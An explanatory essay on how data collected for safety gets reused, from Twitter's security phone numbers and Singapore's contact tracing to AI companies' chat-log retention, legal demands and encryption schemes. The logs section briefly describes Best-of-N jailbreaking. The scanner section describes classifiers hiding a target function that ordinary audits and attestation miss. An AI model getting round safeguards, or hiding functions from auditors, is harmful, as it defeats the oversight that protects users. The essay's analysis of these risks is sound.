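From May 2013, Twitter, now called X, asked users for a phone number or email address to protect their accounts, with messages such as "Safeguard your account". It used these details to send login codes, reset passwords and unlock accounts it had blocked for suspicious activity. By September 2019, more than 140 million people had provided them. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, Twitter also used the details to target advertising.

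Advertisers uploaded lists of phone numbers or email addresses to Twitter, which compared them with the details its users had given and showed ads to anyone who matched. People who had given a number only to receive login codes therefore became easier for advertisers to reach, although Twitter didn't share their numbers with the advertisers.

Twitter settled the case in May 2022 and paid $150 million, or about $1.07 for each person affected. The settlement bars the company from profiting from the details and requires it to offer ways to secure an account without a phone number.

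X now wants to end the settlement early. In its *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside or, in the Alternative, Modify Decision and Order* (2026), X says that nobody planned to deceive users, that its engineers failed to keep security data apart from advertising data, and that Twitter disclosed the problem itself in October 2019. If this is true, and it may well be, the company used the security details of a very large number of people for advertising without anyone deciding to do so.

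X also argues that users had agreed to this use of their data. A California appeal court held in January 2026 that Twitter's privacy policy clearly described using phone numbers and email addresses for both security and advertising. The state's supreme court has since agreed to review the case, though X says the review covers only whether the plaintiff had the right to sue. X's claim that users agreed is hard to reconcile with its claim that the use was accidental, since a company can't easily warn people about something it doesn't intend to do.

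Contrary to the appeal court, the FTC tells other companies in its guidance that people can rely on what a company says when it asks for their data, regardless of any policy elsewhere on its website. The FTC's view is closer to how people behave, because few read a privacy policy before entering a phone number to secure an account.

The FTC invited public comment on the petition in June 2026. A letter that Senator Markey's office (2026) published the next month urged the agency to reject the petition, arguing that any company could otherwise escape an order by changing its name.

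Unwanted advertising is a mild harm, but misuse of security data can also make people less safe. Someone who expects a company to exploit her phone number may decide not to use login codes, which makes her account easier to hijack and use to frame her.

### Contact tracing and the police

Singapore's TraceTogether programme was designed to protect people from disease rather than abuse. A phone app or small token recorded nearby devices so that health officials could find people who had been close to someone with COVID-19. According to Fortune (2021), the government promised strict limits on the data and published the app's source code, which developers around the world helped to improve. In June 2020, Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, said the government would use the data only for contact tracing.

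Balakrishnan was wrong because Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code lets the police demand any data for a criminal investigation, and nobody had exempted TraceTogether. He later told parliament that neither he nor his engineers had thought of police use, according to Mothership (2021). Outside developers could study the source code, but they could not have found the problem there because it was in the law.

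The public learned on 4 January 2021 that Singapore's police could use TraceTogether data, when Desmond Tan, a minister of state, confirmed it in response to a question from a member of parliament (*Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, 2021). Four days later, Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information acknowledged "our error" in *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021).

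The government kept the power but narrowed it. A bill described in the ministry's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious offence, including terrorism, kidnapping, rape, killing, and drug crimes that carry the death penalty. An official who misused the data could face a fine of 20,000 Singapore dollars and two years in prison.

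During the debate on the first exception, several members of parliament asked the government to add more offences, such as molestation. The minister refused, though he agreed that the data would help solve those crimes too, according to a speech published by Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs (2021).

In practice, the police had requested the data only once, for a murder in May 2020, and obtained nothing useful because the suspect had not installed the app. In April 2022, Shanmugam confirmed in *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data for Criminal Investigations* (2022) that this was still the only request.

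By 1 February 2024, the government had deleted the data as promised, except for the data from the murder case, which the police will keep indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction, according to *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024). By the government's own account, the request for that data produced nothing useful.

It is less clear how much the episode damaged public trust. Fortune reported that support fell, but the government said in February 2021 that more than 80% of the population had downloaded the app or collected a token. That figure doesn't measure how many people still carried them.

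### Pupils' private writing

Journalists asked Vancouver Public Schools, a district in Washington state, for its records and got far more than they wanted.

The district used Gaggle, a program that monitors what pupils write on school devices, day and night. It alerts school staff to signs of bullying, self-harm or suicide. About 1,500 American school districts use it, according to New West Record. Reporters from The Seattle Times and the Associated Press filed a public-records request to find out what it flagged. Fortune (2025), which carried their investigation, reported that the district sent them almost 3,500 documents without removing the sensitive parts.

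The Hechinger Report published examples from the pupils' documents. One pupil had asked a search engine "Why does my boyfriend hit me?", another had threatened suicide in an email to someone who didn't return their love, and a gay teenager had written about homophobic parents in an online diary. The documents had no password, and The Independent noted that anyone with the link could read them, so the boyfriend could have read them if somebody had sent it to him.

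Pupils' writing became subject to records requests without the district deciding to use it for a new purpose, because every alert created a record and a public body has to respond to requests for its records. A program that searches for distress also collects the most private things pupils write in one place, so a leak does much more damage than a leak of the same number of ordinary school emails.

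An alert can harm a pupil even when the records stay secure, because it reveals something about them to an adult. *Beyond the Classroom*, a legal analysis of Gaggle, argues that monitoring has exposed some students' sexual orientation without their consent and put them at risk at home. It adds that pupils without their own computer have to use school accounts for everything, so they can't keep their private lives away from the software. A pupil in danger may well be glad that a counsellor read her message, but she could also decide not to ask for help if she knows that staff may read everything.

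### Subpoenas for the names of critics

The phone number that protects an anonymous account can also identify its owner. Since 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes the deportation agency ICE, has sought such details about people who criticise ICE online.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has used administrative subpoenas, which are demands for records that an agency signs itself and sends to a company without a judge's review. If the company refuses, the agency must drop the demand or ask a court to enforce it, as IBTimes UK's *DHS Sends Subpoenas to Google, Meta, Reddit, and Discord* explains. The New York Times reported on 13 February 2026 that DHS had sent hundreds of these subpoenas to technology companies in recent months, according to a summary by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

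ICE sent nearly 500 such subpoenas to Meta, Google and Twitter from 2018 to 2020, according to *A List of ICE Subpoenas to Tech Companies* (2026) by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. That casts some doubt on IBTimes UK's claim that the government used to send them sparingly, in cases like child abduction and customs fraud, though the number doesn't show whom ICE was investigating. The bigger change may be in the targets, who now include people documenting ICE's activities in their own communities and international students who attended a protest.

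The EFF, which campaigns against these investigations, calls them unlawful, but challenges to a subpoena don't always end in a ruling. In one case in northern California, a user called Doe in court papers contested a subpoena for his data. His lawyer knew of five such challenges to DHS. Doe pointed out that nobody had confirmed there were no other demands for his data, or that the government wouldn't investigate him later. If an agency withdraws a subpoena as soon as somebody contests it, that person stays anonymous, but no judge decides whether the practice is legal, and the next user has to bring a new challenge.

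Most users can't contest a subpoena unless the company tells them about it. Only five challenges to the hundreds of subpoenas are known, and the public doesn't know what happened to most of the other subpoenas. Thompson (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, asked technology companies how many subpoenas they had obeyed, how many they had refused, and how often they had told the user. Governments can also demand the conversation logs that AI companies keep.

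### Forged emergencies

Criminals have obtained user data by pretending to be the police. SecurityWeek explains that police can send a company an emergency data request when there is no time to get a subpoena. Someone may die if the company delays a real request, so it has a strong reason to hand over the data before verifying the request. Extortionists who file false copyright claims exploit the same kind of haste.

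The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (November 2024) warned companies about forged requests. Criminals break into the email accounts of police departments and other government bodies, or buy stolen passwords for them, and send the requests from those accounts. Checking the sender's address doesn't help, because the address is real. Krebs on Security (2024) described services that sell this kind of access.

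The senders of some of the forged requests claimed that a person would suffer badly unless the company replied, according to The Paypers. Companies handed over usernames, email addresses and phone numbers, though other attempts failed. In March 2023, US prosecutors charged two men with hacking a government portal connected to 16 law enforcement databases. According to Krebs on Security, both men allegedly belonged to a group that used forged emergency requests to threaten and extort people.

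The FBI based its warning partly on a rise in posts about the method on criminal forums. Such posts show interest in forged requests but not how many succeed, and a company that answered one may never find out it was forged. Companies can defend themselves by calling the police department on a number they looked up themselves, and by releasing only what the emergency requires. To find a kidnapped child, for example, police may need a phone's location, but they rarely need a year of messages.

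### A scanner with a hidden target

In each of these cases, an organisation already held the data. Software on users' own devices could search for new data while appearing to do only the job that justified it.

A service that can't read its users' encrypted messages can't check their pictures for child sexual abuse either. One proposed solution is client-side scanning, in which the user's phone checks each picture before encrypting it. The phone uses a perceptual hash, which turns a picture into a list of numbers in such a way that similar pictures produce similar numbers. It flags a picture X if

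distance(H(X), d) < T

where H(X) is the picture's hash, d is the hash of any known illegal picture in a database, and T is the greatest distance that still counts as a match. Supporters say this carries little risk because the scanner can only find copies of pictures already on the list.

Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, showed that this reassurance does not hold for scanners based on machine learning. They trained ten scanners to find copies of listed pictures and also to recognise one person's face, with a different person for each scanner. They then tested each scanner on photos of its person that it had never seen, and compared the results with those of ten ordinary scanners. The table gives the median results.

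| | Ordinary scanner | Scanner with a hidden target |
|---|---|---|
| New photos of the target flagged | 1.2% | 67.2% |
| Copies of listed pictures found | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| False alarms per million other pictures | 2,873 | 2,774 |

The hidden task barely affected the scanner's performance on its official one, so measuring its accuracy or counting its false alarms would not reveal the hidden task. A general test for face recognition would also miss it, because the scanner recognised hardly anyone except its target. The attacker could switch on the hidden function by adding just one picture to the database, altered so slightly that it still looked like an ordinary entry. When a single scanner searched for all ten people at once, it flagged about 51% of their new photos.

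In the median case, only 48% of the pictures that the scanners matched to a target showed that person, and the results varied widely between targets. Somebody would have to sort through the matches, but an agency looking for one dissident might think that worth the effort.

An attacker would also need a lot of control over the system. Jain and colleagues assume that the attacker supplies the scanning algorithm, can add to the database, and sees the flagged pictures. A government that required every messaging service to use its scanner could have that control. The study was a laboratory test that used pictures of dogs in place of illegal ones, and it is not evidence that any existing scanner has a hidden target.

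An auditor who suspected a particular target and had photos of that person could easily expose the hidden function. Without a suspected target, the auditor would have to guess whose face to test. Inspecting the scanner might not help, since Jain and colleagues found no visible difference in how its internal layers responded to pictures with and without faces. Simpler hashing methods would be harder to subvert this way, but they make more mistakes and would expose more innocent people's pictures.

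People send about 4.5 billion pictures a day over encrypted services. At the error rates in the table, a scanner would wrongly flag more than 12 million of them. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, but it wouldn't remove the hidden function. When the threshold was set so that 99% of the official matches were correct, the scanners still flagged about 65% of the target's new photos.

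### When is a second use legitimate?

Banning every new use of safety data would also hurt people. Singapore's government asked members of parliament to imagine the police trying to stop a second terrorist attack after a first. Contact-tracing data might identify the others involved within hours. The police could already obtain phone and bank records in such a case, so it's hard to explain why they shouldn't be able to obtain contact-tracing data.

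Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) also argued, in a letter to the UN's expert on privacy, that the new law restricted a power the police already had. This is correct, because before the law the police could use the data to investigate any crime. But people who had believed the minister in June 2020 thought the police couldn't use it at all, so to them the law took away a protection.

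The terrorist attack was hypothetical, and the only real request on record produced nothing useful. Such attacks are rare, though, and a single success might justify the power. But contact tracing also saves lives, and it depends on people carrying the app. The government credited its digital tools with cutting the average time to trace contacts from four days to less than a day and a half. If many people left their phones at home for fear of the police, the resulting infections might kill more people than the investigations saved.

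Knowing the kind of data is also not enough to judge whether a second use is acceptable. The Delhi High Court ordered Meta to hand over subscriber details so that Neeraj Joshi could find out who was filing copyright complaints against him, which could help a victim stop an attack. DHS asked for similar details about ICE's critics, which could expose someone who had only expressed an opinion.

A limit on what data can be used for must bind the people who might want to break it. Balakrishnan's promise didn't bind the police, but the 2021 law did, because it overrode every other law and punished misuse. The limit must also be narrow, such as "finding people exposed to an infection", because "safety" could cover almost any investigation. And the new purpose must be defensible in itself, since a legislature can pass a precise law against criticising the government.

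Independent authorisation means that someone outside the organisation requesting the data decides whether it may have it. Singapore required an officer of at least inspector rank to make each request and the police's own Criminal Investigation Department to approve it. These rules probably prevent careless requests, but both the requester and the approver work for the police. The offices that held the data provided a useful second check because they had to refuse requests about lesser crimes, but they would normally depend on the police to tell them what the crime was. A judge is better placed to refuse. In an emergency there may be no time to ask one, but a judge could still review the request a few days later.

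Notifying people of requests for their data lets them object. Police sometimes have good reason to delay this notice. Singapore's minister explained that officers are more likely to ask witnesses for data first, to avoid alerting a suspect. But a delay should have an end date, because users can't challenge a request they never hear about. Notice would also help expose forged emergency requests. If a woman learns that a distant police department asked for her address, she can call the department, which may then discover that someone has broken into its email.

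Deletion is the most reliable protection, because nobody can subpoena, leak or sell data that no longer exists. This is especially true of copies of identity documents. But early deletion can hurt the people the records protect. Someone falsely accused may need an old log to prove that a stranger was using her account, and a man convicted of murder may need the police file for an appeal. A service can delete records on a fixed schedule, except those needed for an open report, appeal or court case. If the law allows it, a school could similarly delete an alert once a counsellor has helped the pupil, keeping a note that the conversation took place but no copy of the diary.

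## What happens to the conversation logs that AI companies keep for safety?

AI companies keep conversation logs, which record what users type and what the AI replies, partly to catch people who misuse their models. The companies already delete many chats on a fixed schedule, but the schedules have exceptions, and a court can suspend them. A log can reveal far more than a phone number. Ana might ask a chatbot whether her former manager can sue her over the video, and an hour later about her divorce or her sleeping pills.

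### How long do chats last?

When someone deletes a chat with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, the company removes it from storage within 30 days, but Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* lists longer periods for some other records. If users let Anthropic train its models on their chats, it may remove identifying details and keep copies for up to five years. Anthropic also uses models called misuse classifiers to score chats for likely violations. If they flag a chat, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the scores for up to seven.

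OpenAI also removes deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days, unless it has to keep them for legal or security reasons, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It applies the same 30-day limit to the logs of businesses that connect their own software to its models. Companies and universities with their own ChatGPT workspaces decide how long to keep their members' chats.

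A chat that nobody deletes can last much longer. In November 2025, OpenAI described a random sample of consumer conversations that went back to December 2022, almost three years earlier.

The seven-year limit on scores matters because a score means little without the text behind it. Suppose Ana jokes to Claude that she could strangle her manager, and a classifier scores the message as a threat. Anthropic deletes the message after two years but keeps the score for five more. Anyone who obtained the record during those five years would learn that software had once rated her as dangerous, but neither they nor Ana could check what she had written. Anthropic has some reason to store old scores, since it can presumably use them to recognise people who keep breaking its rules.

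### Why companies want to store chats

Some attacks look harmless one request at a time. In Best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will get past the safeguards. If each version has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who sends 300 has a 95% chance that at least one will work. A company that deletes every request as soon as it answers can't connect the 300 attempts.

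Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave another example in a briefing covered by Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. In one conversation, someone asks about a weakness in a company's software. In a later one, they ask about remote access or what security tools can detect. An honest security engineer might ask any of these questions, but together they may point to a planned break-in.

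Logs can also protect the customer. A thief who steals a bank's password for an AI service will send requests that each look ordinary. Software can spot the theft only by comparing the requests with a record of the bank's usual traffic.

A company could delete the text and keep only a score for each request. It could still detect someone who sets off many weak alarms, like the Best-of-N attacker, but probably not the person in Houze's example, because none of that person's questions would score highly.

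The argument for storing chats is convincing in principle, but the public evidence for it is thin. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports substantial evidence of attempted misuse, some of it involving stolen passwords. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI said, when announcing its plans, how many attacks stored logs had exposed. It is also unclear how long a company needs to keep logs, since a patient attacker could spread an operation over several months. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic argued for a "meaningful period of time" without explaining why that should be 30 days.

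### The 2026 dispute over business customers

Many businesses had avoided storage through zero data retention (ZDR), under which the AI company doesn't keep prompts and replies after processing them. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering ZDR with its strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic would store every prompt and reply for 30 days on every platform that offered these models. Nothing changed for consumers, whose chats Anthropic was already storing.

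By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored text. If software flags something, a small group of approved reviewers may look at it, and each time they do is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its software has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Customers can keep zero data retention (ZDR) by staying with older models.

Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular. In an August risk report that Axios quoted, the company acknowledged that the rule put its business at risk, especially if competitors didn't adopt a similar one, but called it essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

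OpenAI didn't follow, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find patterns across conversations while keeping ZDR. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer can store the text on its own infrastructure. OpenAI is also developing an option in which OpenAI stores the text, encrypted with keys that only the customer controls. Software examines the conversations and sends OpenAI a short signal with the type and severity of any problem. OpenAI's staff can't read the text even when the software flags it, though the customer may choose to show it to them. The one exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for its staff to examine and report, as it already did under ZDR.

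On 1 September, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can keep the data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys, and have flags sent to their own security staff. Anthropic designed it with more than 100 customers, including large banks. Many of them accepted that someone should review the flags but wanted their own staff to do it, because the logs could contain legal advice or unpublished financial information that outsiders are not allowed to see.

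| | Who stores the text | Who holds the keys | Who can read flagged text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic or a cloud provider | Anthropic or the cloud provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | The customer or OpenAI | The customer | The customer |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, if it chooses | The customer, if it chooses | The customer, if it chooses fully automated review |
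| Ordinary consumer chats | The AI company | The AI company | The AI company's reviewers |

Important details of both newer systems are still missing. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that the technical details of OpenAI's system were not public. OpenAI promised to start its rollout and publish a technical white paper in September, but the paper doesn't appear to have come out by early December, and it isn't clear how many customers have the system. Anthropic has a white paper on the privacy controls for its 30-day rule, but for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards it hasn't disclosed how long a period of traffic its software examines, as Help Net Security observed. According to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*, customers will store the data under their own retention policies, so the minimum retention period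 Anthropic needs is also uncertain.

Anthropic was still introducing its new system in phases after the release of Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Anthropic's *Covered Models* allows eligible customers to use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal business until the new system is ready. Classifiers still check each request as it arrives.

This concession is hard to reconcile with the claim that 30 days of storage was essential. Anthropic may consider established companies unlikely to attack anyone, which is reasonable. But thieves can still steal their passwords, and Anthropic gave password theft as one of its reasons for storing the data. Anthropic has apparently decided it can accept this risk for a few months, perhaps because customers would otherwise have gone to OpenAI.

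People with personal accounts get neither system. Private Safety Processing is for eligible businesses, Anthropic's alternative is for organisations, and consumer ChatGPT plans keep their existing settings. Private Safety Processing also doesn't provide the stronger long-term protection that OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) promised ChatGPT users. OpenAI said it would encrypt their messages on their own devices, use software to look for safety problems, and send only serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, to a small team of human reviewers.

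A business customer's privacy is also different from its employees' privacy. If Ana's new employer adopts one of these systems, its security department may be able to read what she types and will receive any alert about it. Under ordinary ZDR, the AI company would keep no copy, though the employer might keep its own. An employer that starts storing chats to catch hackers could later search them to find staff who are looking for another job.

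### How often do governments ask for chats?

Government demands for OpenAI users' data have grown quickly. The table combines figures from OpenAI's reports for the second half of 2024 and the second half of 2025, and from its *Trust & transparency*.

| Type of request | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content, such as names and payment details | 57 | 224 | 620 |
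| Content, such as prompts and replies | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 |
| Total | 71 | 309 | 794 |

The total rose elevenfold in eighteen months. User growth explains only a little of the recent rise. OpenAI counted 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2025, and OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says over a billion people were using its models each week in October 2026. That is an increase of about a quarter in almost a year, while requests more than doubled from one half-year to the next. Investigators seem to be turning to AI companies more often as they learn what the logs contain.

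The numbers are still small. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data about 392 accounts, or roughly one for every two million weekly users. Many of the requests may have been proper. A search warrant for a murder suspect's chats, for example, is an ordinary part of an investigation and needs a judge's approval. OpenAI's totals don't show which agencies asked or why, so we can't tell from them how many requests resembled the subpoenas for the names of ICE's critics.

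OpenAI disclosed data in response to 68% of the requests it received in the second half of 2025. The share was 83% for content requests, but OpenAI disclosed data for only one of the ten emergency requests. Criminals forge emergency requests, so the low figure may reflect careful checking. Some of the ten may also have concerned people without an account, or dangers that OpenAI didn't consider serious enough.

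Anthropic reported far fewer requests for the same six months, with 20 non-content requests, two content requests and no emergency requests. Its smaller number of users probably explains much of the difference. It provided data in nine of the 22 cases, including both content requests. With so few cases, this lower disclosure rate is weak evidence that Anthropic resists requests more firmly than OpenAI does. Anthropic also promises to notify affected users, except in emergencies or where it believes the law forbids it.

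Anthropic also received seven preservation requests, in which an agency asks a company to keep an account's data while the agency seeks a legal order to obtain it. In the United States, an agency can ask for the data to be kept for 90 days. An investigator can therefore stop a scheduled deletion before having the right to read the data.

Both companies' figures above exclude American national-security demands, which companies may publish only in broad ranges. OpenAI's range for the second half of 2025 was 0 to 249. Anthropic reports these demands after a one-year delay, and its range for 2024 was 0 to 99.

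### The lawsuit that stopped deletion

Government requests usually concern particular accounts, but a civil lawsuit can reach the chats of millions of people who have nothing to do with the dispute. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers and authors brought similar claims. The plaintiffs wanted to search ChatGPT's replies for copies of their work.

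On 13 May 2025, the magistrate judge in the case ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, even when a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*). OpenAI had truthfully told users that it would remove their deleted chats within 30 days, but its promise couldn't bind the court, just as the Singaporean minister's promise couldn't bind the police.

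The order covered personal ChatGPT accounts, small teams, and most businesses that used OpenAI's models in their own software. It didn't affect customers with zero data retention (ZDR) because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to keep. This is the best evidence that not storing chats protects people more reliably than storing them and promising to delete them.

OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025. Under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), the company still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Someone in Chicago who deleted a chat in June 2025 therefore couldn't assume it was gone. OpenAI also had to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to websites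 the publishers had named. In October 2025, the company said that only a small legal and security team could open the remaining data, and that it would use the data only to meet legal obligations.

The publishers also wanted to examine chats. According to OpenAI, they first demanded 1.4 billion conversations and later a random sample of 20 million. OpenAI offered to search the sample for text from their articles and hand over only the matches, but the publishers refused. A search would have exposed fewer private conversations, but a random sample lets both sides estimate how often ChatGPT copies articles.

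Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI in November to produce all 20 million chat logs with identifying details removed. District judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he rejected OpenAI's argument about users' privacy. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* (2026) gives one of his reasons, which was that users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose phone calls investigators secretly record. That is true, but few people who ask a chatbot about an illness expect a newspaper's lawyers to read the question.

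OpenAI complied, with controls meant to prevent the Times from copying or printing irrelevant chats. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million more logs. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes these logs as recently discovered and anonymous. They predate a filter OpenAI installed to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

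Removing names makes a chat safer to share, but it can't guarantee anonymity. A chat that mentions a rare illness, a small town and a job at the town's only school may identify its author without a name. If the software that removes names left enough identifying details in one chat in 10,000, a sample of 20 million would contain 2,000 identifiable chats.

A company can also get into trouble for deleting too much. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for, among other things, deleting ChatGPT logs. Even if the accusation fails, a company that expects lawsuits has a reason to keep more logs than its safety team needs. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) notes that OpenAI holds tens of billions of logs in the ordinary course of business.

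### The Tumbler Ridge chats

Sometimes the logs are evidence for the people who were hurt. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025 but did not alert the police, and she opened another. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are suing the company, and OpenAI fought to keep her conversations with ChatGPT secret.

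On 3 December 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, ordered most of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations made public on 8 December. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), she found that OpenAI had not given specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the public's interest in court records. News reports had already revealed many of the conversations. OpenAI cited the Canadian police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but the police had not asked for secrecy, and the province opposed secrecy.

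Corley allowed narrow redactions, including of advice on making explosives and other weapons. She refused the plaintiffs' request to remove possible sexual content involving a minor. She wrote that ChatGPT's replies to someone who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems were a central issue in the case.

OpenAI had relied on the Stored Communications Act, an American law that restricts when companies may disclose their users' electronic communications. Corley found that the company had failed to show that the law applies to ChatGPT, though she didn't need to decide whether it ever could. If other courts conclude that the law doesn't cover chatbots, a private opponent in a lawsuit could find it easier to get someone's chats from an AI company than their emails from an email provider, even if that person has never harmed anyone.

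The release differs from using security phone numbers for advertising or unmasking a critic because the chats concern the harm at issue, the attacker is dead, and secrecy would have protected OpenAI's reputation as well as her privacy. If OpenAI had deleted everything from the banned account after 30 days, any evidence in it would have disappeared months before the attack. A rule that let companies quickly erase all dangerous conversations would also let them erase proof of what their products had told people.

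### Contractors who read chats

Strangers can read logs that never leave the company's control. In September, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI was paying hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. OpenAI did this to improve the product rather than to look for misuse, though one aim, making ChatGPT less sycophantic, can also be a safety matter.

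The contractors can't see usernames, but they can read whole conversations. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that a summary above each prompt sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. OpenAI says it first removes personal information with a model called Privacy Filter. On its page about the model, OpenAI warns that the filter can miss unusual identifiers and remove too little when it has little context. OpenAI acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can reach the contractors.

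Later that month, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action, a lawsuit on behalf of everyone in the same position. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports their claim that OpenAI misled users about privacy while "strangers" at outside companies reviewed millions of conversations without consent. No court has ruled on the claim. The reviews themselves are much better established than the figure of millions, because Cox saw internal documents and real prompts.

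The case may depend on what OpenAI told its users. When Cox asked OpenAI where it had told users that people might read their chats, the company didn't answer, though it pointed to a help page after he published. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models, for users who opt in. Constantin explains that EU law requires a company to inform people about such sharing when it collects their data, even if the recipients can't identify them.

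A person who accepts that software may scan her chats for bomb recipes hasn't necessarily agreed to let a contractor read about her marriage to improve the product. The same stored conversation can serve both purposes, but using it for the second without a clear warning is function creep, even if the product gets better.

### Can shorter storage or encryption prevent reuse?

Keeping chats for less time protects them only if the company deletes them before anyone demands them. As the New York case showed, a court can order a company to keep chats that it would otherwise have deleted.

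Exceptions for flagged chats weaken this protection further. If users deleted a billion harmless chats and the company's classifiers wrongly flagged one in a thousand, the company would keep a million innocent conversations for the longer period. These are likely to include more talk of violence, sex or despair than the chats it erases, so they would be among the most damaging to leak. The company could reduce the harm by having a person or a better model recheck flagged chats within a month and erase the wrongly flagged ones, along with their scores.

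Businesses are better protected when they hold the encryption keys to their stored chats. Without the key, a contractor or dishonest employee at the AI company can't read a chat, and neither can a hacker who breaks into the company's systems. The company also can't hand over the text in response to a search warrant, so the agency seeking it has to ask the customer, who can hire a lawyer and object. Anthropic says it already prefers agencies to approach its customers directly, where possible.

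The keys don't protect the data sought in most of the requests that companies receive. In the first half of 2026, 78% of requests to OpenAI were only for non-content data, such as names, email addresses and payment details, which the company needs to run an account. Safety signals are records too, so if OpenAI stores a note that a law firm's account triggered a severe warning about cyberattacks, an investigator could ask for the note even though OpenAI can't read the conversation.

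The keys also don't protect the text while software examines it. A classifier can't look for an attack in scrambled text, so at some point the system has to decrypt it, and the customer has to trust whoever controls that system. OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain how Private Safety Processing handles this. One possible answer comes from a talk by an OpenAI engineer, Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, about confidential computing and remote attestation. Together they generally work like this:

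1. A processor runs the safety software in a sealed part of its memory, which it keeps encrypted so that even the people operating the machine can't look inside.
2. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a secret key built into the chip.
3. The customer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a program it has approved. If they match, the customer sends the key to its logs.
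4. The software decrypts and examines the logs inside the sealed memory and sends out only a short result, such as the type and severity of a problem.

This would give the customer something to check instead of a promise. If OpenAI changed the software to search for something new, whether by choice or under a court order, the fingerprint would change, and the customer could withhold its key. However, the customer still has to trust the chip's maker and whoever inspected the program. Companies update safety software often, and few customers could examine every version. Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved problems, along with appeals and the response to security incidents.

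A matching fingerprint proves which program is running, but it doesn't reveal everything the program detects. Someone who controls a text classifier might train it to flag a particular political group, much as Jain and colleagues hid a face search in an image scanner. The attestation would still be valid, because the customer would have approved the compromised classifier. Limiting the output to a few fixed categories would make the hidden function less useful, but a false warning about "cyber misuse" could still draw attention to an account.

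Appeals are also difficult if nobody at OpenAI can read a flagged conversation, because nobody there can see that the classifier made a mistake. The customer can clear itself by sharing the text, but a law firm may have no right to share its clients' secrets. The firm could face the same kind of choice as the anonymous activist who must give an address to contest a copyright complaint. An independent reviewer with permission to see confidential material could help if both the customer and the AI company trusted the verdict.

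None of these technical protections currently helps Ana when she uses a chatbot at home. She can delete a chat, turn off training, and avoid typing names, but she can't hold the encryption keys or make the company delete a flagged conversation early. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a legal remedy. His "AI privilege", described in VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*, would make conversations with a chatbot confidential, like those with a doctor or lawyer.

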